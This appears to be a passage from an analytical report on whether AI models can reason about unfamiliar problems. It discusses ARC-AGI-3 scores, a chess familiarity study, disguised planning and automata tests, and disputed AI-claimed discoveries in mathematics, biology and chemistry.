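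ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected efficiency to still distinguish humans from AI after AI learned to finish the games, but found that once a model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. However, the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

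Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort suggest that memory had been a bigger obstacle than reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning off. With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest effort, 17.5% at low effort, and 35.2% with no extended reasoning. It may have done better with no extended reasoning than at low effort because a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

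Astra also wrote unusually good notes. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote one program to find its way through the maze game, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Astra therefore used its knowledge of algebra and programming in games that need no specialist knowledge. Even when facts about a test's subject don't help, it is hard to stop a system from using general tools like these.

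### What the ARC scores show

The results count strongly against the idea that models can't work out a rule they haven't already learned. Astra had no instructions, the private games were different from the public ones, and it learned them faster than most of the people who had finished them. The results also count against the strong form of the foundation's claim about knowledge, because models had no body of facts about these games to draw on.

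A weaker form of the claim has not been ruled out. Because computers can generate small games and check who has won, a developer could have trained Astra on a huge number of imitations, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation tries to discount systems prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but it tests commercial models from outside and can't inspect their training. Specialised systems also do well on the games. In August 2025, a team from Tufa Labs won the preview contest with 12.58%, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Those systems ran offline, without a commercial model.

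Some evidence comes from outside ARC. OpenAI points to a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included records of the game. But the game is a sequel to a very popular one, and much of what people had written about the original probably still applied.

ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step up in capability but doesn't claim it is AGI. The foundation had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It notes that the games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal to find. Research and business have none of these features, and a scientist may spend years without learning whether there is anything to find.

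The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should measure something closer to the ability people fear. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027, and its tasks will require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can discover rules that a designer put into the test, but someone worried about novel weapons needs to know whether it can discover things that no designer knew about.

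### Chess positions that nobody has played

ARC's designers can only guess how close their puzzles are to a model's training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) found a way to estimate this in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They wanted to vary the relevant priors, the learned examples or patterns close enough to a problem to help solve it. Databases record which chess positions people have played, so a researcher can tell roughly how familiar a position is without seeing the training data. People have played only a tiny fraction of the around 10⁴³ possible positions.

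The study used 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three grades:

- Familiar positions come from openings and appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Intermediate positions result from ten random legal moves by each side and don't appear in the database, though they still look somewhat like ordinary chess.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, which produces boards that would almost never occur in a real game.

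Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers measured the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. They had Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, judge the position from the player's side before and after the move:

loss = min[ max(0, before − after), 1,000 ]

If a player is ahead by 1.5 pawns before a move and by 0.3 pawns after it, the move has lost 120 centipawns. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as the best move, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, because the rules treat it as losing the game.

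| Position | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14.0 | 0.2% | 34.8 | 2.2% |
| Intermediate | 207.2 | 8.2% | 434.1 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 728.6 | 51.6% | 829.7 | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence. Good moves may be harder to find on an unfamiliar board, but the rules don't change, so someone who has learned how a bishop moves should not start moving it like a rook. Even when the researchers looked only at legal moves, the GPT models they tested without extended reasoning did no better on unfamiliar boards than a program that picked legal moves at random.

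Pleiss and colleagues tested GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. Moderate effort greatly reduced its average loss, to 11.7 on familiar positions and 298.8 on unfamiliar ones. They stress, however, that the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss rose from about 16 to about 25. They also found that 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but by only 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorised.

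The same figures can also be read as evidence that reasoning did more than improve retrieval. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's loss from about 850 to 299 on unfamiliar boards and from about 50 to 12 on familiar ones. The ratio between the two losses grew because the loss on familiar boards became so small, but the difference between them fell from about 800 to under 300. Illegal moves on unfamiliar boards also fell from 65% to 12% when counted in one of the two requested notations. On intermediate boards, which don't appear in the database either, GPT-5 stopped making illegal moves. If reasoning only improved retrieval, we wouldn't expect it to help this much on boards that gave GPT-5 so little to retrieve.

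### Why unfamiliar boards may also be harder

The player to move is in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones, because the pieces stand on random squares. A player in check must answer the threat to the king, so most otherwise legal moves are illegal. Depending on the model, positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the unfamiliar positions that began in check but in only 0.9% of the rest. Much of the apparent forgetting of the rules is therefore a failure to notice or answer a check. Checks don't explain all of it, since even without a check every model made more illegal moves on unfamiliar boards than on intermediate ones.

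A limit on answer length made Claude's result worse. It cut off 40% of Claude's answers on unfamiliar boards, because the model started to reason in text when the instructions asked only for a move and a short explanation. Excluding those answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The remaining positions may have been easier than average, though, so 54.3% may understate the true rate.

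The study also didn't test human players. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which both beginners and experts made errors less than 1% of the time when identifying checks in an unfamiliar notation. But those people were answering a simple question about a board, while the models had to reconstruct the whole board from a line of letters and digits, which many people would find difficult too. The researchers didn't test other ways of presenting the position to the models.

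For comparison, they included Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves, but its average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three grades. Some grades may be harder for everyone. Leela may also be better at positions like those in its own practice games, so its results don't show how much of the language models' decline comes from difficulty.

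A final limit is the choice of models and settings. The researchers ran Gemini and Claude at their lowest reasoning settings and tested only GPT-5, from August 2025, with more reasoning. They found that progress was slowing between GPT generations, with the average loss on unfamiliar boards falling by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But three models at low settings are a weak basis for a forecast. ARC-AGI-3 scores also looked flat in the spring of 2026, shortly before they rose sharply.

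### Disguised planning problems

A researcher can also make a problem unfamiliar by changing only its words, which keeps its logical difficulty the same. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the solver has to rearrange a few stacked blocks, moving one at a time. In a disguised version, "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The prompt still explains all the rules, so the solver only has to ignore what the words usually mean.

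*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 300 of these problems. It focused on QwQ 32B, the Alibaba model that gained so much from thinking in Yang and colleagues' experiment. QwQ solved 96% of the problems in their normal form but only about a third in the disguise just described. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without QwQ's training in reasoning, fell from 38% to zero.

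Across 15 disguises, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the choice of words. It did worst when the new words had a misleading logic of their own, such as "open" and "close" or "plant" and "harvest", and better when they were unrelated. This kind of error is what we would expect if models mostly rely on recall, since learned associations pull the model towards the wrong answer. Those associations would probably mislead people too, though perhaps not as strongly.

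When the researchers disguised Blocksworld by replacing its words with random strings of letters, QwQ recognised the problem and translated it back. It needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other disguises. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that QwQ's training data included some version of the disguised problems. In this case, replacing the words with gibberish made the problem easier to recall than replacing them with other words, even though it may look like a stricter test.

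Kharlapenko and colleagues also recorded the patterns of activity inside the model that stood for each action and compared them across disguised versions of the puzzle. Early in the chain of thought, the patterns for "attack" and its equivalents in the other versions had little in common. After about 7,000 tokens, they were much more alike, so the model was representing the action by its role in the puzzle instead of by the word's usual meaning.

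To check whether this helped, the researchers copied patterns from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, and accuracy rose to as much as 43%. This is good evidence that the model was not just looking up stored solutions but building a representation suited to the problem, although it did so slowly and still failed most of the time.

When they had the model Alibaba built QwQ from read QwQ's chains of thought, they found much the same change in it. So the ability to give a word a new meaning seems to come from the first stage of training, while reasoning training teaches a model to write enough for that ability to be useful. If that's right, the boundary between knowledge and reasoning is less sharp than both critics and defenders of language models tend to assume.

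### Unseen problems about automata

*Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) used a problem from computer science courses. A finite automaton is a simple imaginary machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time, changes its internal state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. A student might have to design one that accepts a string of a's and b's only if the third-to-last symbol is an a. This machine needs eight states, one for each possible pattern of the last three symbols.

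All three models in the study answered every question about the theory correctly, and they solved 84% to 90% of 90 design problems collected from textbooks and the internet. They did much worse on 180 problems that the researchers had made themselves.

| Model | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.0% | 29.3% |

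In one of the new problems, the fourth-to-last symbol had to be an a, and "bb" could not appear before any a. All three models got it wrong, though they had solved the version with the third-to-last symbol.

Shelat and colleagues argue that the gap is due to a failure to reason, because the instructions were the same for both sets. But the new problems were harder. Shelat and colleagues rated 41% of the new problems as difficult, which usually meant that the smallest correct machine had at least 13 states. A model that reasons soundly but occasionally slips will fail more often on a machine with more states. If it gets each state right 98% of the time, it will get an eight-state machine right 85% of the time and a 20-state machine right 67% of the time. A fair comparison would need published and new problems that require machines of the same size.

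The models' responses to hints also suggest that they have trouble with long, exact work. After a wrong answer, the researchers first gave examples of strings that the machine handled wrongly, and by the last hint they named the exact error, such as a missing connection between two states. The model then only had to fix that error without breaking another part of the machine, yet on the difficult problems between 39% and 54% of the wrong answers were still wrong after the last hint. When the researchers had Gemini try four standard ways to build each machine, its score on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0%, but GPT-5.1 improved by less than four points.

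### Whether the results conflict

The ARC-AGI-3 results and the three familiarity studies seem to conflict mostly because they tested different generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 seems to show that models learn unfamiliar tasks faster than people do, while the familiarity studies seem to show that models do much worse when a task is unfamiliar. Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in both the ARC-AGI-3 results and the chess study, did very badly in both. It scored 0.50% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in spring 2026 and proposed illegal moves on 72% of the unfamiliar chess boards, so the two methods agree for models of that generation. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores come from Astra and later models, which none of the familiarity studies included.

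The simplest explanation is that reasoning about new problems improved greatly during 2026. But the tasks also differ, so today's models might still do poorly in the familiarity studies. In ARC-AGI-3, a player can press a key, see what happens and adjust. In the chess study, a model had one attempt and was never told that its move was illegal. A system may be excellent at learning from feedback but unreliable at applying a set of rules without it. That difference would be important for risk because feedback comes much faster in software than in biology.

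Neither kind of test measures the combination of expert knowledge and novel reasoning. The ARC games deliberately leave out specialist knowledge, and the chess study requires only rules that appear many times in every model's training data.

The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the chess study with Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon at full reasoning effort, with no tools and no limit that cuts answers short. The study's code is public, so anyone could generate new boards that no developer has trained on. Each grade should contain the same share of positions in check and similar numbers of legal moves. Human players should get the same positions in the same form, and some of the models should get them as a plain list of pieces and squares.

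If the newest models reason well in general, they should make almost no illegal moves in any of the three grades. If a model makes no illegal moves across 500 positions in a grade, its true rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. The quality of the models' moves might still decline on unfamiliar boards, but by no more than it does for people. If the models owe their ARC scores mainly to practice on similar games, their illegal moves should still increase sharply as the boards become less familiar.

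Chess would become a weaker test if developers also trained on random boards once the study became well known. A version with changed rules would be harder to prepare for. Testers could invent a new knight move after the models had finished training, explain it in the prompt, and count how often each model used the old move instead.

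## Whether AI systems have made discoveries of their own

Discoveries are better evidence of the ability that people fear than solutions to test puzzles, whose designers already know the answers. When Patel asked in 2023 why language models had made no discoveries, Amodei agreed that there had been no big ones. By December 2026, AI companies and researchers had claimed hundreds of discoveries, mostly in mathematics. These claims are harder to judge than test scores because people took part in most of the work, and the companies that announced them have models to sell.

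### Four questions to ask

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, which was a useful literature search rather than a discovery.

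Four questions help to avoid this kind of mistake:

1. Was the result new? GPT-5's ten solutions were not.
2. Who chose the problem? Anyone who gives a system a famous problem has already told it that the answer is worth having.
3. Who checked the result? A proof-checking program or an outside expert is more convincing than the company that made the model.
4. Was the key idea already in the literature? A result can be new even if the idea behind it is old.

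The main test of novel reasoning is whether the key idea had already been published, but who chose the problem is a better guide to how far a system could get without an expert to direct it.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed, according to the equations, would become infinite in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that a blow-up can happen. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster.

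According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it ran its model on all six that remained open. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at roughly $6–10 million. The model solved only Navier–Stokes, which mathematicians had expected to be the next of the six to be solved.

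OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every logical step. The code ran without errors, and NPR found a consensus among mathematicians that the result is correct, although several of them called the 166-page paper almost unreadable. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported in October that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the software has not checked the argument in the paper. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI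 says it won't claim one.

The originality of the proof is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year using Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, but The Pioneer reports that the company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

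Outsiders can't settle that without access to the training data, but they can check what was already in print. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of his programme to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups using an outside force. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* notes that OpenAI's proof also depends on a force designed for the purpose. The general strategy was therefore already in the literature, although nobody had published a way to make it work for Navier–Stokes.

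On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a case that mathematicians care about more. Five days later, they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof.

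### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. These figures don't give the model's success rate, because some correct results may have seemed too minor to publish and some published ones may be wrong. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, so outsiders can't see how much guidance the model had.

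A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, more than 200 of these results had no machine check at that point. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

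Lean doesn't check whether a result is new or important, so people still have to read the papers and search the literature, which will be slow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. For most of the 372 families, it's therefore too early to say whether the key idea was new.

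Smaller sets of problems show more clearly how often AI succeeds. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested AI on 68 open Erdős problems. In the run with a fixed budget, the AI solved two, or 3%. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a study in which Google DeepMind reported solutions to nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years. DeepMind's system paired language models with Lean, a program that checked the proofs. In both cases, people had chosen the problems long before. Successes seem real but uncommon, though a company that can afford thousands of attempts will still have many.

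### Who supplied the ideas

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory is free of contradictions and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first part. Five outside physicists then checked whether its Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponds to the real problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that it does, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

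The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. On this account, the model mainly supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour. Finishing the programme probably took many smaller ideas too, since nobody had managed it for decades, but the main plan was Balaban's. Witten guesses that a solution to the second part of the problem, for which there is no such plan, is still a long way off.

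OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, from three dimensions to any number. The other disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The disproof would be more surprising, because computer scientists had long assumed the hypothesis was true.

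There is a better record of who did what in Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Alpöge, who posted the proof on 20 November, says he chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he writes, and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. The discovery was joint, and some of its new reasoning went beyond his expertise.

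News reports disagree about how well others have checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified it. A more careful article in the same newspaper three days later says that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the statement at the top of the code is the real Riemann hypothesis. A person has to confirm this, because Lean only checks whether the code proves the statement it is given. Both reports may be right about different steps, since, according to Globes, Andrew Sutherland of MIT and at least three other mathematicians had run the code successfully. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

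### A pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a "novel enzyme system". Scripps News reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase and filed a report. The pattern occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's best-known gene-editing tools.

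People chose the broad subject, but the agents decided what was interesting. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls that a real shift from asking AI to analyse a particular dataset. Anthropic's own scientists checked the work, and no journal had reviewed it. The scientists don't know what the sequences do, so they can't say whether the system could edit genes. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) quotes one biologist's complaint that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part.

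Whether the finding was new is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same system. He had put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He can't show that Anthropic used them, but he thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested. The two groups may have found the same system independently, which often happens in science. Anthropic could help settle this by searching its training data for Mestre's material and publishing the agents' full records.

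Even if Claude found the pattern without help, the idea of looking for repeats near unusual genes was familiar from CRISPR. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, says AI is good at finding rare things in large amounts of data, rather than at making imaginative breakthroughs. He also points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, so the agents had expert guidance.

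### A month of chemistry

Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one gave AI more freedom to choose its problem. According to Inc. Russia, they connected Gemini 4 Argon to Maria, a platform that runs Molecule.one's robotic laboratory, and asked the system to find a promising research direction by itself. It chose a way to form bonds between carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule. This normally takes several operations, but the system proposed doing them all in one vessel.

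The system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and the robots carried them out. Most of the reactions failed. Chemists then noticed that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the system correct the conditions. After 31 days, the team had made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

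This is the best example so far of AI both choosing a problem and testing its answer in a laboratory. But a compound can be missing from a catalogue because nobody sells it, even if chemists have already described it. That a specialised reagent exists also suggests that chemists already had another way to remove the nitrogen. Probably only the combination of steps and conditions was new, and people had to rescue the work partway through. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in industry.

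### What scientists think of AI's ideas

Companies announce their successes and seldom mention failed attempts. Systematic studies avoid this problem by collecting ordinary ideas along with the good ones. The largest, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A program extracted the scientific puzzle and background from each paper and removed anything that gave away the authors' own hypothesis. The researchers then had 26 language models suggest hypotheses, and 6,749 of the papers' authors rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and whether they would adopt them.

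Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in the social sciences. Models without reasoning training tended to suggest similar ideas to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. Every model was less likely than people to propose that one thing has no effect on another. Bao and colleagues attribute this to scientists seldom publishing such results, which leaves the knowledge of what failed in laboratory notebooks. A system that learned only from published text would therefore tend to repeat failures that experts know to avoid.

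The scientists were biased toward ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. When they decided whether to adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted for about two and a half times as much as its novelty. A low rating might therefore mean that an idea was bad or that it was unfamiliar. The models also worked on problems that people had chosen, and nobody tested the ideas in a laboratory. Only about one scientist responded for every 18 papers, although Bao and colleagues found no sign that those who responded differed from the rest. Because the scientists did not rate other people's hypotheses alongside the models', we can't tell from the scores whether AI's ideas were better or worse than human ones.

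The study is more informative about the critic Gwern's daydreaming program would need. When Bao and colleagues had AI models rate the same ideas, the models' ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model they trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69% of pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist considered more novel. That is well above chance, but a search through billions of combinations needs a critic that can reject nearly all the bad ones.

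An earlier study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), casts some doubt on whether choosing the right pair of concepts helps. Research group leaders scored more than 4,000 AI-generated ideas from 1 to 5 for interest. The average was 2.4, and about a quarter received a 4 or 5. Ideas built on pairs of concepts that a program predicted would be highly cited did no better than ideas built on random pairs. But the study used older models, and an interesting idea may still be wrong.

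### Facts seen only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) attributes a model's ability to make discoveries to "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The reasoning is based on a statistical rule from 1953. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were each the only one of their species she saw, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. Similarly, if many facts in a dataset appear only once, there are probably many more true facts that it doesn't contain.

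A model that goes beyond its training data can produce both discoveries and falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues imagine a frontier of statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle. If each statement on the frontier has a probability p of being true, the model would produce on average p/(1 − p) discoveries for every falsehood. That is one discovery per falsehood at p = 50%, and one for every nine falsehoods at p = 10%.

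They then derive limits on discovery. If the model's confidence is well calibrated and the dataset is large, these simplify to:

α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

D is the expected share of the model's statements that are discoveries, and μ is the share of training examples that are monofacts. The chance that a frontier statement is true lies between α and β, and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. If μ is 30%, α is 10%, β is 50% and ρ is 40%, D would be between 1.8% and 15%. The range is typically this wide because researchers have no good way to measure α and β.

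To test the theory, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two fairly small models on materials science. The models learned from the November 2024 version of a materials database, then had to name materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. For each material, they received the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure that hid its composition. A monofact here was a combination of elements that appeared only once in training. The researchers varied the share of monofacts from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same. In a similar genetics experiment, a model had to find the one change to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity in three types of cell.

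In both fields, models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries. Longer reasoning raised the number of discoveries but didn't remove this effect. The effect disappeared when models were trained on the same examples three or five times, which fits the idea that repetition pushes a model towards memorising. Training on DNA data alone gave models no general ability to discover materials, but adding DNA data rich in monofacts to the materials data helped a little. At least in these experiments, a model's ability to make discoveries in a field depended on data from that field, as people who think models mostly recall would expect.

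More monofacts usually also mean more variety, so the researchers ran a version that always used 10,000 examples covering the same 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased as the share of monofacts rose. This control isn't perfect, because raising that share also makes the remaining combinations repeat more often. With no monofacts, each combination appeared twice. With 40% monofacts, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra repetition of those 1,000.

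The larger limit is that the study counted a model as making a discovery if it reproduced an answer already in a database, to a problem the researchers had narrowed down for it. This tests whether a model can go beyond its training data, but it doesn't require a new concept or the judgement to pick a good problem. The models in the study were also much smaller than those behind the claims in mathematics.

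### Training a model on the past

Many of these disputes are about whether the answer was already in the model's training data. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that would rule this out. Researchers would train a model only on text from before Einstein's theory of general relativity and see whether it came up with the theory.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1914 doesn't produce convincing results, and that modern knowledge still interferes after further training on old text. The only sure way to exclude that knowledge is to train a new model from scratch. The paper describes one such model, GPT-1914, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It is about as capable as GPT-2, a 2019 model that no one would expect to do physics. Researchers don't yet know whether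 a model limited to old text could reason as well as a modern one.

Even a new model can accidentally pick up later knowledge, for example from a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which was trained on text up to 1913, and tests it with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after 1913 suggests that later text got into the training data. These projects have done part of the preparation for testing whether a model can rediscover a major theory, but there has not yet been a convincing attempt.

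The choice of cutoff date would affect what the test shows. Einstein published an early form of the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on text up to 1913 could have read the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model can't come up with. The questions could also give too much away. For example, asking what falling from a roof has to do with gravity would point the model to a connection that Einstein had to find himself. A success would be strong evidence of novel reasoning, but a failure could just mean that there wasn't enough old text to train a capable model.

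Nuclear fission would be a more useful test than relativity for judging risk. Researchers could train a model only on text written up to late 1938, give it the chemical result that puzzled Meitner and Frisch, and ask for an explanation. More text survives from before 1938 than from before 1907, and a success would show that a model can make the kind of discovery that led to a new weapon.

### Where the successes cluster

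The strongest claims differ in how far AI worked alone and in how well others have checked the results.

| Claim | Was it new? | Who chose the problem? | Who checked it? | Was the key idea in the literature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Apparently | People | Lean, though the code and paper differ | The general strategy was |
| OpenAI's remaining 719 manuscripts | Unsettled for most | People | Lean, for about 42% of main results | Unknown for most |
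| Yang–Mills, first part | Apparently | People | Lean and five physicists | Yes, largely |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes, if correct | A person | Lean, with the statement still to confirm | Partly unclear; Claude supplied key steps |
| Enzyme system | Disputed | People chose the field, AI the target | Anthropic's own scientists | Similar patterns were known |
| Nitrogen removal | Partly | AI | A robotic laboratory and chemists | Probably in part |

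The best-verified successes are all in mathematics. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the ease of checking results. Checking takes almost no effort in mathematics, but in biomedicine each test is slow and gives only part of the answer. The chemistry project shows the difference on a small scale, since planning the experiments took half an hour but the whole project took a month.

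The companies have also tried harder in mathematics. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* points out that unsolved problems make good training material, because a program can reward a model for a correct proof. So despite the pattern, models may reason equally well about biology but have no quick way to find out which of their ideas are right. Better automated laboratories would help in that case, but much less if the models' ideas were poor. The chemistry result slightly favours the first explanation, but it is only one project, and chemists had to step in.

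### New connections and new concepts

Some discoveries combine existing knowledge, and others introduce a new way of thinking. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) separates solving a hard but well-understood problem from having a new conceptual idea, one that makes people say "I get it now" and build on it. Its example is August Kekulé's realisation that the benzene molecule is a ring. In June 2025, the article's author knew of no language model that had done anything similar.

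AI systems have now made new connections between existing ideas. In one of the clearest examples, the historian Mark Humphries asked GPT-6.2 Astra who had drawn an unsigned sketchbook from 1808. In 22 minutes it named a French aristocrat, based partly on a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution. Humphries then obtained the man's diary, which describes making one of the drawings. Specialists in Canadian history hardly knew the sources that held the clues, so this is very close to the kind of connection Patel had asked about. The large mathematical results go further, because they combine known strategies with long chains of new steps.

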